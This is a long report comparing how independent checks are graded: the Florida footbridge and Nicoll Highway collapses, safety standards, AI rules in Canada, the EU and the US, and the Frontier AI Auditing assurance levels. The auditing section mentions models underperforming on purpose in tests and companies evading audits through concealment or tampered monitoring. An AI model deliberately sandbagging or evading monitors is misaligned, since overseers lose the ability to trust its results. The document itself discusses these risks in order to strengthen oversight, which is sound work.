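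Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. It did not have the required qualification either. FDOT had turned down the firm's application in 2013 because its engineers had not shown enough relevant experience, but FDOT's website later mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified, FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and FDOT did not check its own records.

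FDOT's engineers had looked at the plans themselves. At a meeting in June 2016, twenty months before the collapse, they correctly warned FIGG to pay particular attention to the sideways forces at the joints through every phase of stressing. But FDOT's review was high-level and included no calculations, and its written comments from that week were marked as needing no response. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. FDOT left it to Louis Berger to verify that design, and Louis Berger did not look at the joints.

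### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, while the span was still in a yard beside the road, workers removing its temporary supports heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. FIGG looked at photographs and expected MCM to seal the cracks.

On 10 March, crews moved the span into place over the road and loosened the steel rods inside the diagonal, as planned. The cracks then grew sharply, some to more than 40 times the 0.4-millimetre width that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. Two days later, MCM sent FIGG photographs and called some of the cracks "rather large". FIGG replied that it did not see a safety issue.

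FIGG reasoned that if the cracks had worsened when crews loosened the rods, tightening them would return the bridge to its earlier condition. But tightening the rods could not repair the cracked concrete, and because the rods sloped with the diagonal, it added more sideways push than downward pressure. Florida required an independent review of design changes. FIGG did not seek one because it did not consider a return to an earlier condition to be a change, but the NTSB concluded that it was one.

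On the morning of 15 March, FIGG presented its plan to the university, FDOT, MCM and Bolton, Perez, and told them there was no safety concern. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, FIGG's lead engineer also said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs, but FIGG's minutes leave this out. Bolton, Perez says that somebody at the meeting asked for a peer review of the repairs, but crews were already preparing to tighten the rods. Nobody had told Bolton, Perez about the work in time for it to bring in its specialist inspector. The bridge fell just after the crew finished tightening the rods, while cars waited at a red light underneath.

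None of the five organisations stopped the work or closed the road. Bolton, Perez had the authority to close the road, but only jointly with FDOT and the university. FDOT had closed other bridges for safety during construction before. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that every organisation seemed to have decided the bridge must be all right if the lead designer said so.

### An excavation beside the Nicoll Highway

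On 20 April 2004, the walls of a 30-metre-deep excavation for an underground railway in Singapore caved in. Part of the Nicoll Highway collapsed too, and four people were killed. The contractor had designed and built the walls and the steel struts between them as temporary works to hold back soft clay until the tunnel was finished.

According to the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's release *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the official inquiry found that the contractor had overestimated the soil's strength in its modelling and made the strutting's connections too weak. The weak connections and deviations during construction left the strutting with about half the strength it needed.

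No outside checker had reviewed the temporary works that contained these errors, because the practice in Singapore was to check only permanent works independently. British highway authorities had extended such checks to temporary works on major structures thirty years earlier.

When the walls moved more than the design predicted, the contractor adjusted its calculations to fit the measurements, a technique called back analysis. This can reveal that the soil is weaker than the designer assumed. The inquiry found that the contractor had abused the technique, and warned that it becomes dangerous when used as curve fitting to justify continuing work. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that the second back analysis did not justify continuing work in that area.

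The Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), says that the contractor and the project's owner, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), relied heavily on readings of the loads in the struts. These readings also turned out to be wrong, and the supposed specialists who supplied them lacked basic knowledge and experience.

An outsider may have spotted the modelling error in time. According to ENR's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around as Singapore Probes Collapse* (2004), LTA's lawyer told the inquiry that a professor had warned LTA the previous September that the contractor was using its simulation software incorrectly. The contractor's engineer allegedly replied that LTA could not dictate the design of temporary works. This account comes from one party to a dispute over responsibility.

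LTA was also badly placed to act as a check. It owned the project, supervised the structural works and housed the unit responsible for building control. The project director, who was responsible for delivering the project, was also its statutory supervisor and was supposed to supervise it impartially. The inquiry advised LTA to consider appointing an outside supervisor, and said supervisors needed enough time to check thoroughly. On the last day, the struts made sounds of structural distress for six hours, but nobody ordered the work to stop.

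### Six ways a check can fail

The two collapses illustrate six weaknesses, most of which remain possible even if the checker works for a different firm:

| Weakness | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scope omits the critical part or stage | The joints in Florida, the temporary works in Singapore | List the parts and stages that the checker must cover |
| The checker relies on the designer's assumptions or data | LTA's use of the faulty strut readings | Separate models and measurements |
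| The checker lacks the necessary competence | Louis Berger's missing qualification | The approving authority confirms it before the check starts |
| The checker has too little time or money | The 45% cut in Louis Berger's fee | Someone other than the designer sets the fee and deadline |
| The work changes after the check | The tightening of the rods | Any structural change reopens the check |
| Nobody has a clear duty to act on a warning | The cracks in Florida, the noises in Singapore | A named person must stop work when a set limit is passed |

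These weaknesses can cause one another. FIGG had not planned for an outside reviewer, so it needed one quickly and cheaply. The reviewer, Louis Berger, saved time by leaving out the joints. If the manual had listed the joints but the fee had stayed at $61,000, Louis Berger might have checked them and skipped something else. FIGG also chose the reviewer and negotiated the price, which a designer could not do under Germany's traditional arrangement.

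The saving was tiny compared with the possible loss. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure US agencies use, the six deaths amount to a loss of $60 million. Spending the other $49,000 would have been worthwhile if it had even a one in 1,200 chance of preventing the collapse. But nobody at FIGG knew that the design contained a fatal error, and if the design had been sound, the extra money would only have provided reassurance.

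Fully funding the 2016 review would not have fixed everything, because the reviewer could not have assessed a repair that FIGG devised in March 2018. The repair needed its own check, and the road needed to be closed during that check.

### New rules in Florida and Singapore

The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers of complex bridges to verify the calculations for every joint and to submit an official letter proving they are qualified before they certify a design. It also recommended that the organisations responsible close a bridge and the road beneath it as soon as anyone detects structural cracks during construction. They would have to support the bridge's full weight, without putting workers on or under it, before reopening either.

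This last rule could have made the biggest difference. If the engineers had classed the damage of 24 February as structural, the span might never have left the yard. But someone would still have had to classify the damage, and FIGG was telling everyone the cracks were harmless. A limit based on a crack's measured width or depth would leave less to the designer's judgement. FDOT's specifications already treated cracks deeper than half an inch as generally structural, and by 13 March some were three to four inches deep.

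In July 2019, Florida passed a law requiring FDOT to review the design of any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it. FDOT had already reviewed this bridge's plans several times without checking the calculations, so another review of the same kind would probably not have found the error. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, an American Society of Civil Engineers committee's commentary on the recommendations, stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities in projects where one contract covers both design and construction.

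After the Nicoll Highway collapse, Singapore widened the scope of its checks. The Land Transport Authority began hiring independent consultants to check the temporary works on all its projects, and took over appointing the specialists who monitor those works. According to Create's *The construction failures that caused the Nicoll Highway collapse*, deep temporary retaining structures now have to follow the same safety procedures as permanent works, and designers must consider what happens if one level of struts fails. The collapse began when the ninth level of struts gave way and the rest of the system could not take the extra load.

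### What collapses leave out

Like the surveys of failures, these two cases provide little evidence of how often checks succeed, because accident boards do not report on bridges whose reviewers found the missing steel in time.

Local agencies ran 493 projects under the Florida Department of Transportation's programme between 2014 and 2018, and only three were pedestrian bridges. One of the three collapsed, but three bridges are too few to estimate what share of such bridges are unsafe or what share of their reviews are worthless.

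Looking only at collapses also leaves out many of the errors that reviewers miss. On the Florida bridge, the south joint was even weaker on paper, relative to its load, than the north joint, which failed. The south joint held because the concrete around it happened to be thicker, giving it strength the designers had not intended. Louis Berger had missed that error too, and perhaps nobody would have discovered it if the north joint had been sound.

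The same problem affects the list of weaknesses. Low fees and tight deadlines may be just as common in reviews of bridges that are still standing, so finding them after a collapse doesn't show that they contributed to it. To find out how much a low fee harms a review, researchers would need the fees, hours and findings for a large sample of reviews. They would also need a second, thorough check of the same designs to count what the first one missed.

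## Which rules for software and AI already grade independence?

Engineers who build safety controls for chemical plants and cars have graded the independence of their checks since the 1990s, and much of what they build is software. Canada, the European Union and the United States have since written rules on who checks an AI system. Some of these rules require a more independent checker when the stakes are higher, and others leave the choice to the developer.

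### Safety controls in chemical plants

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. Engineers first decide how reliable the safety function has to be and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means that it fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed, and SIL 4 means between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000.

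An assessor then judges whether the system is safe enough. The standard has two scales for how independent that assessor must be, one for each part of the work:

| Minimum independence of the assessor | Hazard analysis, installation and operation: harm if the system fails | Design and construction of the safety system: SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minor injury | 1 |
| Independent person or department | Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 |
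| Independent department or organisation | Several deaths | 3 |
| Independent organisation | Very many deaths | 4 |

*Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, reproduces the SIL scale from the 2010 edition. In the scale's two middle rows, the more independent assessor is the better choice if the developer has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. British highway authorities treat novelty and complexity in bridges in much the same way.

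The standard needs two scales because a SIL measures how much of the risk a single function has to remove, not how much harm could result. If a tank also has a relief valve and a blast wall, its controller may need only SIL 1, even though an explosion could kill dozens of people. A colleague could then assess the controller, but an independent organisation would have to assess the hazard analysis, in which engineers decided how much to rely on the valve and the wall. This is sensible because a mistake in that analysis could give the controller too low a SIL and therefore too lenient an assessor.

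Even the lowest level of independence rules out checking one's own work. An "independent person" may work in the same office as the people who did the work but must have no direct responsibility for it.

Omron, another maker of industrial controls, quotes guidance on the standard that lets a company use its own staff even at the highest level, the "independent organisation". The staff need the right skills, and their management and resources must be separate from those of the developers. A large company could therefore assess a SIL 4 system internally. A ten-person firm might have to hire an outsider even for SIL 1 if everyone there had worked on the system.

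Assessors mostly examine the developer's evidence, such as specifications and test records, so they can inherit the developer's assumptions. They do not have to build a second controller for comparison, whereas a British bridge checker has to build a second model. Assessors must make an assessment before the hazards are introduced, for example, before anyone fills a chemical tank.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. A fault that could kill people in everyday driving gets a D if drivers could hardly ever control it, but only a B if nearly all of them could. For a B, the standard recommends a safety assessment by someone other than the author. For a C, it requires an assessor who doesn't report to the same direct superior, and for a D, one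 who is independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. This assessor may still work for the same carmaker. The assessor also considers the results of earlier reviews and audits, according to the automotive website 42HOW. One of these reviews covers the hazard analysis that produced the grade, and it requires the most independent kind of reviewer whatever the grade. Otherwise, an engineer who wrongly graded a steering fault as an A would also remove the independent reviewer most likely to notice the mistake.

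### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has graded its federal government's automated decisions since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa, or help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, has amended the directive several times. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

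The department that wants to use a system starts by answering 65 questions about its risks, worth up to 169 points. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage:

score = risk points ÷ 169

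If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk points. The score then sets the impact level:

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
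| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A human | Treasury Board |

The peer review column comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last two columns follow the draft of the latest amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The requirement for a human decision at levels III and IV already appeared in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That version also let a department avoid peer review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, an option that the draft removed.

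The official who makes the final decision checks individual cases, while the peer reviewer checks the system, so they catch different mistakes. An official may notice that the system has misread one applicant's income, but is unlikely to notice that it rejects applicants from one region slightly too often. If the system's recommendation is already on the screen, the official's check is also primed, like that of the nurse who hears the dose before reading the label.

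### How the score can mislead

EN 1990 puts a structure in its top class if a collapse would do very great harm of any one kind. The Canadian score instead adds up points from all its questions, so a department can't read the level as a measure of harm alone. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, money and the environment, are worth at most 52 points, and the questions about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31% and be in level II. This extreme case is unlikely, because a system that can do serious harm will usually also get points for using personal data.

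The deduction for safeguards can also move a system down a level. Suppose a system for deciding disability benefits has 95 risk points, or 56% of the possible total, which puts it in level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the risk points fall to about 81, or 48%, and the system is in level II. It still needs one expert reviewer, but a human no longer has to make the final decision. A system stays in level IV after the deduction only if it starts with at least about 90% of all possible risk points.

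Some reduction is reasonable, because good safeguards make a system less dangerous. However, the department answers the questions about safeguards itself, and consultation and data quality procedures may be poor substitutes for a human decision-maker. The tool's instructions also direct departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about a system it bought from a vendor could therefore get a lower level than one that has studied the same system carefully. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until the department finds out.

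Peer reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes in the grading. Their first task is to check the answers against the available information and confirm the level, and if they find discrepancies, they should not proceed until the department has addressed them. But level I systems have no peer review, so no reviewer sees a system that a department wrongly puts in that level. The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance and could still notice the mistake. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by requiring an independent review of every hazard analysis.

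### Who reviews the Canadian systems?

The department chooses its own reviewers. They can come from another government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm, and should have at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent combination of education and work. Departments should preferably pick people from outside and avoid arrangements in which two departments review each other's systems. The guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, which reviewers must disclose and departments must assess. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

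Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they don't necessarily have to reproduce its results. The guide encourages them to talk to the project team throughout, which helps them understand a complicated system but also makes them more likely to absorb the team's assumptions. Two separate reports at level IV provide some protection, although both reviewers may rely on the same documents from the department.

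The reviewers can't stop a launch. They send their findings to the department, which prepares a response and may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. A senior official considers both documents before the system goes into use. At level IV, the Treasury Board must approve the system, so the decision is made outside the department, much as a British highway authority, rather than the checker, decides whether construction may begin.

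Publication also gives outsiders a chance to object. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments required departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer review's findings before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication, the department may instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer.

Canada's immigration department has published both documents for a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. The National Research Council, another federal body, did the peer review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants were trying to work out from one another's experiences how officials had judged them. The study also found that the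 assessment did not adequately capture the harm caused by waiting and uncertainty. People who post about visas on Reddit are probably more worried or frustrated than the average applicant, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. But a reviewer who checks answers to a fixed questionnaire can easily miss a harm that none of the questions cover.

### Do Canadian departments comply?

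No published study appears to measure what share of the systems covered by the directive have the required assessment and peer review. The available counts suggest only that compliance started slowly. Soon after the directive took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

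In April 2024, the public register had 18 assessments, while a researcher named Redden had found hundreds of federal uses of AI, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The government replied that many of these uses, such as technology for monitoring nature, don't directly affect individuals or businesses and so don't need an assessment. Dividing 18 by the number of AI uses would therefore greatly understate compliance. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, names employment, transport and veterans' agencies and the federal police among the bodies that have done assessments, so the practice had spread well beyond the Treasury Board.

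The government released a much larger register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that the government uses 86% of the systems internally. The paper examined how the register describes the systems, including what it leaves out about human discretion and training, but did not check whether each one complied with the directive.

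A researcher could now do that audit with fairly little work. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests linking the register's entries to their impact assessments, only some of which are on the government's public portal. Of the entries covered by the directive, the researcher could count how many have an assessment, how many have a published peer review and how many went into use before the review was finished. Those counts would measure compliance, but not how many faults the reviewers caught.

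### Does every high-risk system in the EU need an outside assessor?

Press accounts of the EU's AI Act often say that an outside body must assess every high-risk AI system. For most kinds of high-risk system, this is wrong. Under Article 43, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, may do the assessment itself:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before it goes on sale |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The developer |
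| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies official standards that cover the requirements | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometrics, if such standards don't exist or the developer applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, usually a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. It must be independent of the developer. The developer can generally choose among notified bodies and pays for the assessment, so this resembles Singapore's register of accredited checkers more than Germany's traditional system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of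 a notified body.

The press accounts are closest to the truth for AI in products. In general, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it also follows standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

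For a program that ranks job applicants, the developer checks its own quality system, technical documentation and development process, and then declares that the program complies. The procedure lets the employee who built the program also check it, which this report calls a self-check. A company could therefore sell the program to employers that reject a million applicants a year, even if nobody outside the development team has assessed it. By contrast, IEC 61508 requires a second person to check a control whose failure could cause only a minor injury.

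The Act's recitals say that outside assessment should be limited at first because existing product certifiers have limited experience with these systems. The European Commission can extend the requirement to the other categories later. A mandatory outside assessment by people who don't understand the system could be worse than a careful self-check, since customers might trust the certificate.

The developer can also influence whether its system counts as high-risk. A system in one of the listed fields is exempt if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer makes this judgement and has to document it. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. Companies will probably find this exemption as hard to apply as Danish designers found the consequence classes, and they have a commercial reason to claim it.

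One provision requires the developer to assess a high-risk system again after substantially modifying it. This addresses a weakness that contributed to the Florida bridge collapse. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the developer planned and described in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The assessor therefore has to judge in advance whether the planned range of changes is safe.

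### The new dates

Companies do not yet have to carry out these assessments. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The rules for the listed fields, such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Act's original general application date was 2 August 2026.

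Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first. Developers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body if no official standards are available by December 2027. If standards are available, developers who follow them in full can assess their systems themselves. Publishing a standard can therefore reduce how independent the check has to be.

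### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14 of the Act has a separate rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum work if applying the rule would be disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

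The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may operate the system. How much the second person adds depends on how independently they judge. Suppose that someone working alone would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. Two people judging independently would both confirm one in a hundred. If the second person is highly dependent on the first, as the nuclear handbook defines high dependence, both would confirm 5.5 in a hundred.

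Both people also see the system's proposed match, so neither check is fully independent of the system. A deployer could improve the check by showing each of them several similar faces and asking which one, if any, is the person in the crowd. It could also include some known false matches to measure how often people confirm them. The Act does not require either step.

### External evaluators for the largest models

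A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests.

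There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite a proper search, such as an early public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

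The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a developer a reason to define "qualified" narrowly or offer unattractive terms. Without any exception, some developers might hire an unqualified evaluator to meet the requirement, as the designer of the Florida bridge did. An approving authority could reduce both problems by judging for itself whether the developer made a genuine search for a qualified evaluator.

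The developer selects the evaluator. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and can demand information or evaluate them itself. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the office among the Omnibus's main changes. The code has only one tier of outside evaluation for these models. Developers assess more serious risks in more depth, but they don't have to use a more independent evaluator for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon than for any other model with systemic risk.

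### US federal agencies review their own systems

The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which includes the results of an independent review. The reviewer works within the agency but must not have been directly involved in developing the system.

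This independent check is internal and has one threshold instead of several levels. A program that helps decide who gets a small benefit and a program that controls safety equipment at a dam could each need a reviewer from its own agency. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if, for example, meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give written reasons and report the waiver.

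An agency that buys a system from a vendor gets a little more independence than the rule requires, because the reviewer and the developer work for different organisations. But the reviewer may share the agency's wish to deploy the system, and may depend on the vendor for access to it. Outsiders can look for missing reviews in the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish, but the agencies write these inventories themselves.

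### Banks judge independence by results

In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. It advised banks to have models validated by people who were not responsible for developing or using them and had no stake in whether they passed. It also advised that validation be more rigorous the more a bank could lose through a faulty model.

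SR 11-7 treated independence as a means of getting honest criticism. Separate reporting lines could help, but regulators were to judge independence by what the validators did. If a validation team had approved 200 models in a row without requiring a change, its separate reporting line would be weak evidence of independence. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person critically reviewed it. The guidance also called for validators to have enough expertise to challenge a model and enough authority to have their objections acted on. The reviewer of the Florida bridge worked for a separate firm but would not have met this standard.

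In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea that the effort should match a model's risk. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or AI agents, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, but may not cover an agent that handles loan applications. Banks must still manage such an agent's risks under their general duties, but they have less specific advice on who should check it.

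IEC 61508 and the British bridge rules call for stricter checks on novel designs. The bank regulators, by contrast, left the models that validators have the least experience with out of their guidance. They had a reason, since badly written guidance could lock in unsuitable methods.

### California and New York ask for disclosure

Two US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and neither requires an outside audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators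 were involved.

A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The law may still have some effect, because customers and journalists can compare companies' disclosures. A developer must also follow its own published framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to get an external evaluation before each major release could therefore break the law by skipping one, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

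An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and lets the developer decide whether to hire an outside auditor.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What sets the level | Who checks at each level | Who appoints the checker | Has anyone measured compliance? |
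|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Harm, or the reliability required of the safety function | Independent person, department or organisation, in rising order | Usually the company responsible for the system | No public figures known |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Another person for B, someone outside the team for C, someone outside the department for D | Usually the carmaker or supplier | No public figures known |
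| Canada's directive | Questionnaire score | No peer reviewer at I, at least one at II and III, at least two at IV | The department using the system | Only partial counts of published assessments |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Field of use, product law and use of standards | The developer for most listed fields, a notified body for some biometrics and most products | The developer, with a public authority stepping in for some biometrics | No, the rules apply from December 2027 |
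| EU code for general-purpose models | Systemic risk | Internal teams and external evaluators, with two exceptions | The developer | No public figures known |
| US federal memorandum | One threshold, "high-impact" | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system | The agency | Only through agencies' own reports |
| US bank guidance | The model's risk to the bank | People able to challenge the model objectively, usually in the bank | The bank | Examiners review individual banks, but no public rate is known |
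| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer's revenue and the computing used in training | No outside checker required | The developer, if it wants one | No outside audits to measure |

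## What outside scrutiny do frontier AI developers face?

California and New York do not require frontier developers to use outside auditors, and the EU's code lets developers choose their own external evaluators. How closely an outsider can examine a new model therefore depends mostly on the developer's policy and its contract with the tester.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than forty co-authors proposed a scale for comparing these examinations. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

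### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time and scope | Access | Methods | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months, one system | Several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, some attacks on the system, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, any concealment |
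| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least, one or more systems and some company practices | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training records and data, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, heavier attacks, confirming that the audited model is the one in use | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in anything not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
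| AAL-3: high | Several years, the whole company | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous, the whole company and its hardware | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several separate teams, hardware tests, rewards for whistleblowers | The company is keeping to an agreed limit, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

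Suppose a company reports that its model failed most of a hacking test. An AAL-1 auditor might give the model a different hacking test, but would mostly trust the company's account of its own test. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun part of the company's test and look for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose. An AAL-3 auditor would have been following the project since before the model existed. An AAL-4 auditor wouldn't trust the company's computers to record accurately what they had been running.

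The levels widen from one system to the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. Staff may use a more capable model with fewer restrictions than the well-controlled public chatbot. The company may loosen a filter after the audit. Thieves may be able to reach the servers that store the model even if the public service is secure.

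According to the paper, auditors could already work at AAL-1, and AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. It suggests that AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon.

### Which developers need which level?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best one at the time.

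These recommendations depend on how advanced a system is, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it could do. A model drops out of the AAL-1 group when it falls more than a year behind, even though it can do as much damage as before. A specialised biology model might never enter the group, because it scores poorly on general tests. The paper acknowledges the second gap and suggests that separate thresholds for particular dangers could fill it.

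The paper connects assurance levels to risk in principle. Higher levels suit risks that people worry about more, and companies with strong reasons to cut corners. Lower levels are enough when a mistaken audit would do little harm. But the authors deliberately don't settle which level each kind of system needs, because they think too many factors affect the choice. There is no equivalent of the Eurocode table, where an engineer can look up a concert hall and find that it needs an outside checker.

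Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Suppose that moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs an extra $550,000, and that a serious failure would do $10 billion of harm. The deeper audit is then worth the money if it reduces the probability of that failure by at least about 1 in 18,000. Staffing these audits may be harder than paying for them, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work.

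### Every level uses an outsider

In the Eurocodes, moving up a level changes who checks the design. On the AAL scale, a third party does the audit at every level, and the main change at higher levels is that the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal audit department independent enough for any level.

The Florida footbridge shows why both scales matter. Its reviewer came from a separate firm but did not check the joints. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit report state its assurance level, what the auditor left out and why. If the reviewer had stated in a letter that it had not checked the joints, the Florida Department of Transportation might have asked who had.

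The two scales are also designed for different kinds of failure. Structural checkers mostly look for honest mistakes, and a designer has little reason to hide a missing beam from them. The upper AALs are meant to catch a company that is lying. That makes them much more expensive, and they would be excessive if the main danger were a faulty test that nobody had noticed.

Auditor independence increases somewhat along the AAL scale. AAL-1 auditors only have to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, the audit firm also needs income from other sources, and staff must wait before moving between auditor and client. At AAL-3, the audit must be funded by someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement. The strongest protection against commercial pressure therefore starts at AAL-3, but the paper recommends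 nothing above AAL-2 for now.

The authors still want the industry to move away from companies paying their own auditors before the market grows much larger. They list insurers, a regulator's fund, an industry levy and business customers as possible payers, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one. Until the payer changes, they say, no fee should depend on the audit's result, and lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit.

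Limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client is harder. In other professions, concern often begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm with five equal clients gets 20% from each, and there may not be many more than five leading AI developers.

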